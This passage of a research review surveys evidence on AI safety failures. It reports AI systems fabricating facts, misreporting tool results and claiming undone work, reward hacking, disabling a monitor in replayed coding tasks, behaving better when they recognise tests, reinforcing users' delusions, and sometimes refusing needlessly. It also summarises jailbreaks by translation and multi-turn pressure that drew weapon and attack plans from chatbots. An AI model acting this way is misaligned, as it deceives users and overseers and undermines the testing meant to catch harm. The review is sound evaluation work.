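For Grok, $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain, and $24 was enough for cyberattacks alone.

The two highest figures are lower bounds, since a failed search can only show that a jailbreak probably costs more than some amount. For example, a tester who spends $42,000 on independent attempts without success can be 95% confident that the average cost of finding one exceeds roughly $14,000. The prices also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and FAR.AI held some attacks back. For some models, adding real expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten.

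These results are consistent with AISI's record of breaking everything it tests, because AISI's experts invented new methods when the old ones failed, while FAR.AI's software recombined old ones. The ranking is probably more reliable than the prices, because all four models faced the same attacks under the same conditions.

FAR.AI argues that the weakest model largely determines how safe the public is, because an attacker can go from one chatbot to the next. This is right if the models are about equally useful to the attacker. If the weakest model is also much less capable, strong safeguards on the others still keep the attacker from getting more capable help.

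According to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, researchers at the technology company Cisco tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, and the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 8% to 88%. The researchers also got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation.

Cisco (2026) lists hate speech, profanity and specialised advice as the kinds of content with the highest risk in single-message tests, so the rates seem to cover much more than bioweapon requests. The worst model's 88% is therefore probably not how often it gives up bioweapon information.

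Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate in multi-turn conversations, at 7.89%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with ten tries would still succeed at least once about 56% of the time. Nova 2 Lite is a smaller model, as its name suggests, which is further evidence that safety under attack doesn't simply increase with capability.

### Plans for violence

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates matters for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, trying to get complete attack plans rather than grading single answers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) reports that two of the platforms produced information for building and detonating a vehicle bomb meant to cause mass casualties. The other two produced information for attacking the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. The answers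 covered specific targets, locations and timing, and each plan took less than 12 hours. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were viable.

Platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but GAO bypassed all these safeguards with common techniques. Because GAO tested the deployed systems, including their filters and account checks, the failures are harder to dismiss than those of a model tested in a laboratory without such safeguards.

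One plan per platform is too few to estimate a failure rate. The tests also can't be used to rank the platforms, because GAO didn't run the same scenario on all four and refers to them only as A to D. GAO adds that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

The information wasn't new, but GAO is concerned that the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. Measuring how much a chatbot adds requires a comparison group, which AISI included in an experiment. It asked people without scientific expertise to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, about one in three of the AI group would have. Writing a feasible protocol doesn't show that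 a person could carry it out.

In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten popular chatbots using accounts set up as 13-year-old boys. The study, published in March 2026, covered 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. The chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

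The products differed widely. Perplexity assisted in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time. Claude also discouraged the violence in 76% of its responses. Character.AI, which offers conversations with fictional characters, encouraged violence seven times. These differences are more informative than the 75% average, because teenagers use particular chatbots and the average gives every product equal weight, however many people use it. The assistance also varied in seriousness. Gemini's advice on shrapnel, for example, is more alarming than ChatGPT's campus maps.

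The study had no adult comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbots protected apparent children any better or worse than adults. To find out, the researchers would have had to run the same scenarios from accounts that differed only in age.

Meta told CNN that it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the tests. OpenAI has since built protections for under-18s into the post-training of GPT-6 Astra, which scored higher than its predecessor in all six categories of OpenAI's tests for teenagers, though none of the six covers planning an attack. OpenAI tests separately for conversations in which violent intent emerges gradually, and reports gains there too.

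### Language models as auditors

People can hold only so many conversations, so Petri, a tool from Anthropic, uses language models to run the tests. One model, the auditor, receives a description of a behaviour to look for. It invents a scenario, plays the user over many turns, and makes up the results when the target model tries to use a tool. A judge model then grades the transcript. Petri is useful for testing dangerous actions, such as wiping a database, because no real database is involved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) used it to study unauthorised hacking without putting any real computer at risk.

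In 2026 researchers used Petri to check whether models follow their developers' published rules. They split Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, into 205 testable rules. Claude Opus 4.5 then tried to get seven models to break each rule, in conversations of up to 30 turns. Claude also reviewed every conversation that the judge had flagged and decided whether it contained a real violation.

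| Model | Flagged | Confirmed | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 30 | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 15 | 7.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25 | 9 | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 7 | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 4 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 33 | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53 | 31 | 15.0% |

The researchers mostly ran one conversation per rule, so small differences mean little. Chance could easily explain a difference between four and nine violations, but not between four and thirty. OpenAI's models improved similarly on OpenAI's own rules, with the violation rate falling from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 5.1% for GPT-5 and 3.6% for GPT-5.2 at its medium reasoning setting. In January 2026, Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also described a downward trend in Petri scores.

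GPT-5.2 broke Anthropic's rules about four times as often as OpenAI's, which is unsurprising because OpenAI never trained it to follow Anthropic's rules. A violation rate measures misalignment only relative to the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, and some of the gap reflects disagreement between the companies. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed an app developer's private instructions when a user asked about them. OpenAI's rules prohibit this, while Anthropic's put more weight on being open with the user.

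Using Claude as the reviewer is a weakness. It confirmed 58% of the flagged conversations from GPT-5.2 but only 20% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap may exist because when a model rarely misbehaves, a larger share of its flagged conversations will be false alarms, or because Claude is lenient towards Claude models. The researchers checked some transcripts themselves, which helps, but it would be better evidence if people graded a random sample without knowing which model wrote each response.

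Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could also explain the falling scores. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would score better as it became more suspicious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. So the Petri trend is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of better behaviour in real use than it appears.

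The same researchers used SURF, an automated prompt search that Murray and colleagues built to find behaviors that models learn unintentionally in post-training. It found 88 to 106 confirmed violations of the highest-priority rules in Anthropic's constitution in each of four Claude models. In three of the models, about three quarters of the violations were fabrications. In the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, they were mostly needless refusals or one-sided political answers.

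One prompt called for a ratio of immune cells from a study but supplied no data. Claude Opus 4.5 invented the percentages and presented them as results. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly calculated that someone should save $132.42 a month, but the prompt required the answer $154.47. The model gave the required figure and justified it with a made-up adjustment that contained an arithmetic error. This can happen without anyone attacking the model, and a student with a misprinted answer sheet might well see it.

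Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 says the model is becoming less prone to fabrication, and SURF's results don't refute this. Because SURF searches for failures, fabrication could account for 72% of the violations it found and still be rare overall. But neither Anthropic's tests nor Petri had identified fabrication as a main problem.

Other gaps appeared in long conversations. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 refused all of 150 malicious coding requests, but the researchers used Petri to get the same model to write about 600 lines of working code for attacking industrial control systems. The 150 refusals are good evidence that the failure rate on similar requests is below about 2%, but they are of little use for predicting how the model behaves in a conversation that builds up over many turns.

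The system cards also contained failures that Petri missed. The researchers found no violations of Anthropic's absolute prohibitions by Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's own testing had found a case in which the model recognised in its reasoning that a chemical product was fentanyl and still gave detailed guidance on making it. Each method finds some failures that the others miss, which suggests that some failures go undetected by all of them.

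### Developers as their own testers

Developers now run large automated attacks on their own models before release. OpenAI's jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra use a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models, as well as live attackers that read the model's replies and adapt over several turns. For the live attackers, OpenAI reports results by the number of attempts, and the model passes only if every attempt fails. Reporting results this way addresses much of Chouldechova and colleagues' complaint that success rates are given without the number of tries.

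The fixed prompts give new models an unfair advantage because attackers developed them against older models. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those tests resemble the fixed set, some of the gap comes from this advantage. OpenAI takes half of its fixed prompts from an attacker it never used in training. This guards against Astra having memorised the attacks, but that attacker also targeted older models. The adaptive tests are fairer because the attacker can adjust to each model, and Astra improved on those as well.

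Safeguards can also weaken from one model to the next. Mowshowitz relays that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance fall in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and adjusted how readily both models refuse high-risk requests. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the outside biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes a related problem. SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different layers of protection. With the biological filters off, an early version rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening, although GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests under the same conditions. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, and the next version refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

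Ordinary users would never have noticed the fault, because the filters hid it. If a jailbreak had got past the filters, the model itself would have offered almost no protection. Testing the layers separately therefore has some value even when the finished product looks safe.

Developers have fixed many flaws that outside testers found. AISI says that its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. OpenAI says that AISI sent it more than a dozen detailed reports around the 2025 releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that these led it to change its products, policy enforcement and classifier training. Developers may fix a vulnerability before the public reads about it, so a published jailbreak often no longer works.

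Anthropic has gone further than patching by pausing general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Four months earlier, in the best public comparison, Claude Fable 5 had been one of the two models that FAR.AI's software couldn't break. That result evidently didn't satisfy the company about its next models.

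### From possible to common

A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, and the time or money it took roughly indicates who could cause it. How often users encounter the failure also depends on how often people make that kind of request.

At the 75% rate in CCDH's test, chatbots would help plan violence in about 7.5 of every million teenage conversations if one in 100,000 involved such planning, and in 750 per million if one in 1,000 did. The test result is consistent with either figure because the researchers wrote all the requests themselves. Petri has the same limitation. Even if it ranks models in the same order as ordinary chats do, a 2% violation rate applies only to conversations in which another model was trying to cause violations.

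## Failure rates measured in ordinary use

A developer can estimate how common failures are by grading a random sample of real conversations, but normally only after the model is released. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tries to estimate failure rates earlier, by having a new model continue conversations that people had with an old one. The paper also gives unusually detailed figures on how often ChatGPT fails in everyday use.

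### Replaying old conversations

Deployment simulation, as they call the method, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. Keep the conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Grade each answer for every known kind of failure. The share that fails is the forecast.
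5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare.

If someone spent three messages arguing with GPT-5.2 about a tax form, GPT-5.4 would receive the whole conversation, including GPT-5.2's replies, and write only the next reply. The simulation therefore can't show how the conversation would have gone with GPT-5.4 from the start. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

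Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories and used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered their hypotheses before release, improved the simulation afterwards, and fixed the final forecasts before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

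The typical forecast of a failure rate was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A true rate of 10 per 100,000, for example, would typically be forecast as about 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That correlation overstates how good the forecasts are, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others and common failures tend to stay common. For GPT-5.4, reusing GPT-5.2's rates gives a correlation of about 0.87, almost as high as the simulation's 0.88.

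Predicting which failures will become more or less common is harder. OpenAI usually relies on a set of deliberately hard prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models failed. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the results showed no change in either direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the hard prompts in 7 of 10.

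The simulation did not beat the naive forecast that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by

−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

where p is the predicted rate and K is the number of failures in N real answers. A lower score means that the forecast made the outcome less surprising. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average.

A few common failures dominate that average. GPT-5.4 misreported tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly (198 per 100,000 predicted, 207 actual). But it predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose. Without that category, the simulation would have beaten the naive forecast. It came closer than the naive forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. So it seems useful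 for spotting large changes, but adds mostly noise where little has changed.

The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, or earning reward in training through a shortcut the developers didn't intend. OpenAI later established that an automated search of simulated conversations would have found it before GPT-5.1's release. For GPT-5.4, the rate predicted from simulation was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2.

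To find out why, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments and much less from changes in what people asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is fairly good news because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict its users.

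OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so stress tests are still needed for the worst harms.

### How often ChatGPT failed

These are the rates that Williams and colleagues measured in real conversations, per 100,000 answers:

| Failure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stating as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 322.3 |
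| Claiming to have done a task it hasn't done | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Claiming first-hand experience of the physical world | 49.0 | 34.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 32.1 |
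| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Helping with non-violent crime | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 8.3 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 3.7 |
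| Reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.2 |

The most common failures are forms of dishonesty. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in about one answer in 310, more often than it produced all eleven kinds of disallowed content combined. That figure excludes honest mistakes, so the total rate of false statements must be higher. Automated searches also found mostly fabrication in three of four Claude models, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI.

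Thirteen of the 20 rates rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The small rises are weak evidence of a difference between the models, because a single model's rates typically vary more from week to week than they differ between one model and the next. Some of that variation comes from changes to the system prompt and other adjustments after release. Such variation is a less likely explanation for the tripling of misreported tool results, particularly since the simulation had predicted it.

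A grader that flags only 3.7 self-harm failures per 100,000 answers must raise very few false alarms. Those false alarms could still be most of what it flags, as with any grader of rare failures.

Later figures are hard to compare with these because OpenAI has since changed its simulation and some of its categories, and it warns that its graders and policies change as well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, far below GPT-5.4's rate, and about 20 disallowed mental-health responses per 100,000, several times GPT-5.4's rate. It is safer to compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI simulated both on the same conversations. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% for GPT-5.5 to 0.07% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while disallowed mental-health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%.

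OpenAI also couldn't check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because the simulation had changed too much. Much of the method's appeal is that outsiders can hold a developer to its predictions, but they can do so only if the developer keeps the measurement fixed long enough to check them.

### Models that recognise tests

Real conversations also have the advantage of not looking like tests. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and looked for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how people oversee or grade the model.

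| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classes the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Model says its alignment is being tested | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The detector flagged 5.1% of simulated conversations, and the other two measures were also close to their real-world rates. Most false alarms in real traffic seem to have come from people trying out the model or getting help with schoolwork.

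The detector identified traditional tests almost perfectly, but many of them were easy to recognize from exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". The detector was also answering a direct question, so its success shows only that the tests contained clues. The other two measures are better evidence that the model noticed those clues unprompted. Thoughts about being tested also seemed to affect the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations.

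Simulating a coding agent is harder because the agent reads files, runs programs and contacts other services. Letting an unreleased model do that on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second model make up the tools' responses. When the second model worked without help, a judge mistook the simulated transcript for the real one 11.6% of the time. When it had the original transcript, the codebase, past tool responses and read-only network access, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

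OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by replaying 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. Astra took 34 actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had voiced this suspicion, Astra still took about 57% fewer of the objectionable actions than Sol.

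That check only removes suspicions that a model writes down, and OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol can. Apollo Research, an outside safety lab, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of its test samples, depending on how much the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

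Less revealing reasoning would also distort the failure rates for ordinary chats. A grader identifies a fabricated fact by checking the answer against the model's reasoning. If the reasoning no longer included signs of uncertainty, the model's measured fabrication rate would fall even if it fabricated facts just as often.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI can't sample ChatGPT's private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats.

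They had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the final answer in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real use. The predictions were off by about a factor of three on average, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. In a related test on three of the models, Williams and colleagues found that predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would fail more often 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could use this method to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not to determine which of two models fails more often when their rates are close.

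The predictions were much worse for six kinds of failure associated with agents, such as inventing tool results or promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the average 3.6-fold error they report across all eight misalignment categories, since six of the eight are these agent-like ones. Whatever the exact figure, it makes sense that short chats from 2023 would poorly predict how a model behaves with tools that were absent from those chats.

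In a separate experiment, 15 models from four companies answered 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged by its own standard whether each answer contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, a test in which one language model stages elaborate scenarios to try to make another misbehave. The two methods ranked these 11 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97 and the same order in 53 of 55 pairs.

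This is surprising, because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. One is that ordinary chats reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour, which also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. The other is that ordinary faults, such as invented facts and badly judged refusals, largely determine Petri's overall scores. In that case the agreement is weak evidence about dangerous behaviour.

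The second explanation seems more plausible, because a greeting can reveal little about whether a model would sabotage its overseers. Alternatively, newer models may do better on both measures, which would make the rankings agree even if the measures had little else in common. Comparing models released at about the same time would help separate these possibilities.

An OpenAI model was also grading OpenAI's competitors. Replacing the judge with o3 reversed only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is an OpenAI model too, so a judge from another company would have been a better check.

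### People in distress

Some published figures that look like failure rates are counts of people who might be harmed by a failure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people, but these figures don't show how ChatGPT responded to the people in any of the groups.

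OpenAI reported that, since August 2025, responses that fell short of its standards had become about 65% rarer for psychosis, mania and suicide, and about 80% rarer for emotional reliance. It gave no starting rates, so a 65% fall could be from 1,000 failures to 350 or from ten to three or four. The standards are also debatable, since the clinicians who graded responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

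Someone in crisis needs to know how often ChatGPT fails people in crisis, which is different from its failure rate across all conversations. That rate can't be calculated reliably from the two sets of figures, because they cover different models and months and use different definitions. About 50 in 100,000 messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of 100,000 answers. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a failure rate of about 7%, but the same calculation for emotional reliance gives 32 failures for every 30 messages that showed attachment, which can't be right if the failures occurred only in response to those messages.

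Anthropic has measured something close to a failure rate for Claude in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to grade 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe form was potential distortion of beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such conversations.

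In the worst of these, Claude told people that intelligence agencies really were stalking them, or that they really were prophets, using words such as "CONFIRMED". It endorsed users' existing beliefs much more often than it invented new ones. In 0.048% of all conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they showed signs of having done something they regretted, often sending a message that Claude had drafted. Both figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot.

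Claude Opus 4.5's grades were within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but each scale has only four levels, so rating a "mild" case as "none" counts as agreement. And two of the three scales mostly measure how much the user hands over to Claude, which isn't always the model's fault.

Rates varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of software conversations, which made up around 40% of traffic. It was also more common among people who seemed more vulnerable. Some of that link may be an artefact, since the same model judged both vulnerability and potential from the same transcript. If the link is mostly real, the people least able to cope with bad advice are also more likely to receive it.

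Sharma and colleagues also graded over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift in what people discussed can't fully explain the increase. The new models may have contributed, and so may changes in which users left ratings or how willing those users were to confide in Claude.

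Users gave these conversations more thumbs-up than average, which is a concern because post-training relies heavily on what people say they prefer. To test whether training would encourage the behaviour, the researchers used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to elicit it. This didn't change the rate of disempowering answers much. The reward model therefore doesn't seem to be causing the problem, but training on its scores wouldn't fix it.

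### What the averages leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic have not broken down any of these failure rates by language, country, age or income. Sharma and colleagues' breakdown by vulnerability is the closest to a comparison between groups of users.

OpenAI's figures also leave out many users. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, coding tools, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and everyone who had opted out of having their data used to improve models. They also excluded the API, through which other companies build ChatGPT's models into their own products. The data therefore don't cover people who use GPT-5.4 through a bank's or clinic's chatbot, which may have different instructions and filters from ChatGPT's.

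Even for the people who are included, an average can hide a large gap. Suppose that 5% of conversations are in languages where the model fails 100 times per 100,000, and that it fails 10 times per 100,000 in the rest. The overall rate is

0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5 per 100,000

A failure rate ten times as high for the minority has raised the overall rate by less than half. That increase is smaller than the typical error in OpenAI's forecasts, so nobody would notice the disparity from the overall rate alone.

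The overall failure rate can fall while the rate in the minority languages rises. If the next model fails 130 times per 100,000 in the minority languages and 8 times in the others, the overall rate falls to 14.1.

OpenAI probably already has enough data to look for gaps of this size. It sampled about 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, so a minority group with 5% of them would have about 35,000. At the rates in the first example, about 35 of those would be failures, compared with three or four at the majority's rate. Chance would almost never cause a difference that large. The comparison would be valid only if the graders worked equally well in each language, which OpenAI would need to check with human ratings.

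For a language with 0.1% of the traffic, the same sample would contain only 700 conversations and probably no more than one or two failures. Measuring the failure rate for that language would require collecting more conversations in it. Outside researchers could start by sorting WildChat by language and replaying each part separately, though they would have no private data to check the results against.

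## Comparing safeguards across languages

Almost all the evidence about safeguards outside English comes from tests. Researchers usually translate harmful English requests and compare the answers. In early tests, models were much more likely to answer these requests in other languages than in English, especially in low-resource languages. Later tests still show gaps, but the pattern is less regular, and for some models English is the least safe language.

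### The finding from 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) found in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* that 79% of harmful requests in low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards, compared with under 1% in English and below 15% in high-resource languages.

The 79% figure counts a request as answered if its translation into any of several languages worked, which gives the attacker extra attempts. If four translations each worked a third of the time, and their successes were independent, at least one would work about 80% of the time. So the figure is a fair estimate of how often a persistent attacker could succeed, but it overstates the risk in any single language.

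Other early studies found smaller gaps in the same direction. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Deng, Zhang and colleagues found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful content as those in high-resource languages, even when users weren't trying to trick the model. *All Languages Matter* (2023) compared four widely used models, all of which gave unsafe answers more often in every other language tested than in English.

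Plain translation seems to have become a weaker attack since then. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sent seven models from five companies single requests translated into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language. English had the lowest rate of harmful answers for every model, but the overall differences between languages could have been due to chance (p = 0.089).

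Marx and Dunaiski contrast their results with the 83% harmful response rate that Deng and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili. The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. Deng and colleagues ran two kinds of test, and the 83% seems to come from the one that added a jailbreak instruction to each request.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports that a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, refused 97.4% to 99.5% of harmful requests, whichever parts of the prompt were in Spanish or Chinese. But the 2023 studies had already found smaller gaps for languages with as much text as these two.

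### Refused in English, answered in translation

The broadest recent test, *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026), compared ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. It counted only the requests that a model had handled safely in English. Averaged over the low-resource languages, the models gave unsafe answers to between 21.9% and 44.4% of those requests, depending on the model.

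Counting only requests that the model handled safely in English separates failures that appear after translation from those that already occur in English. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 harmful requests in English and 30 in Hausa. Some of the 30 are probably requests it would have answered anyway, so they don't show that translation helped the attacker. If 18 of the 30 come from the 80 requests that the model handled safely in English, the bypass rate is 18/80, or 22.5%. This rate is relevant to someone who is refused in English and wants to know whether a translation tool will help.

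The bypass rate is the wrong number for comparing how well the model protects English and Hausa speakers. In the same example, it leaves out eight requests that got unsafe answers in English but not in Hausa. A model that gave unsafe answers at random, 20% of the time in every language, would have a bypass rate of 20% but no language gap. A useful baseline would be how often the model gives an unsafe answer when someone repeats the request in English.

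*The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), by the company Welo Data, appears to describe the same study. The rate of unsafe answers rose by 20 to 25 percentage points outside English for the most affected group of models. For another group it rose by less than 6 points, because those models were unsafe in every language. Translation therefore makes a big difference for some models, but a high bypass rate in others could mostly reflect weak safeguards in general. Welo Data sells multilingual evaluation, which gives it a reason to stress the problem.

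The bypasses were concentrated in certain language families, and the pattern was similar across models. According to Welo Data, the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. If 20% of answers in the Indo-European languages were unsafe, the rate in the other two families would be roughly 29% to 32%. A language's word order made no meaningful difference.

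Poor machine translation may explain the differences between languages, since models and translation software tend to handle the same languages badly. Migone couldn't determine whether translation or the models themselves caused the ordering of languages that the models share. But all ten models received the same translations and still differed in which languages they handled worst. These differences between models remained under every control Migone applied, so at least part of the problem lies in the models.

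The ranking of the models is much less reliable. Migone tried three ways of restricting the comparison to requests handled safely in English, and nine of the ten models changed rank even though their answers stayed the same. A model's rank can depend on which requests are counted. For example, model A might refuse 95 of 100 requests in English, while model B refuses only the 60 most blatant ones. After translation, A answers 19 of its 95 (20%) and B answers 9 of its 60 (15%), so B looks safer. But if A answers only 6 of the 60 requests that both refused in English (10%), it is safer than B on those requests.

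### Separating the causes of a failure

A raw failure rate combines the effects of the model, the request, the language and the translation. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects with item response theory, a family of statistical models used in educational testing to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time.

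They used Deng and colleagues' collection of 315 requests, each in ten languages, and ran every version ten times on 61 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. That produced 1.9 million responses. Their equation for the probability of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ is the logistic function.

| Parameter | Varies by | Meaning |
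|---|---|---|
| θ | model | Overall robustness |
| δ | model and language | How much more or less robust this model is in this language than in English |
| β | request | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ | language | How much harder the language is for all models |
| τ | request and language | Extra difficulty of this particular request in this particular language |
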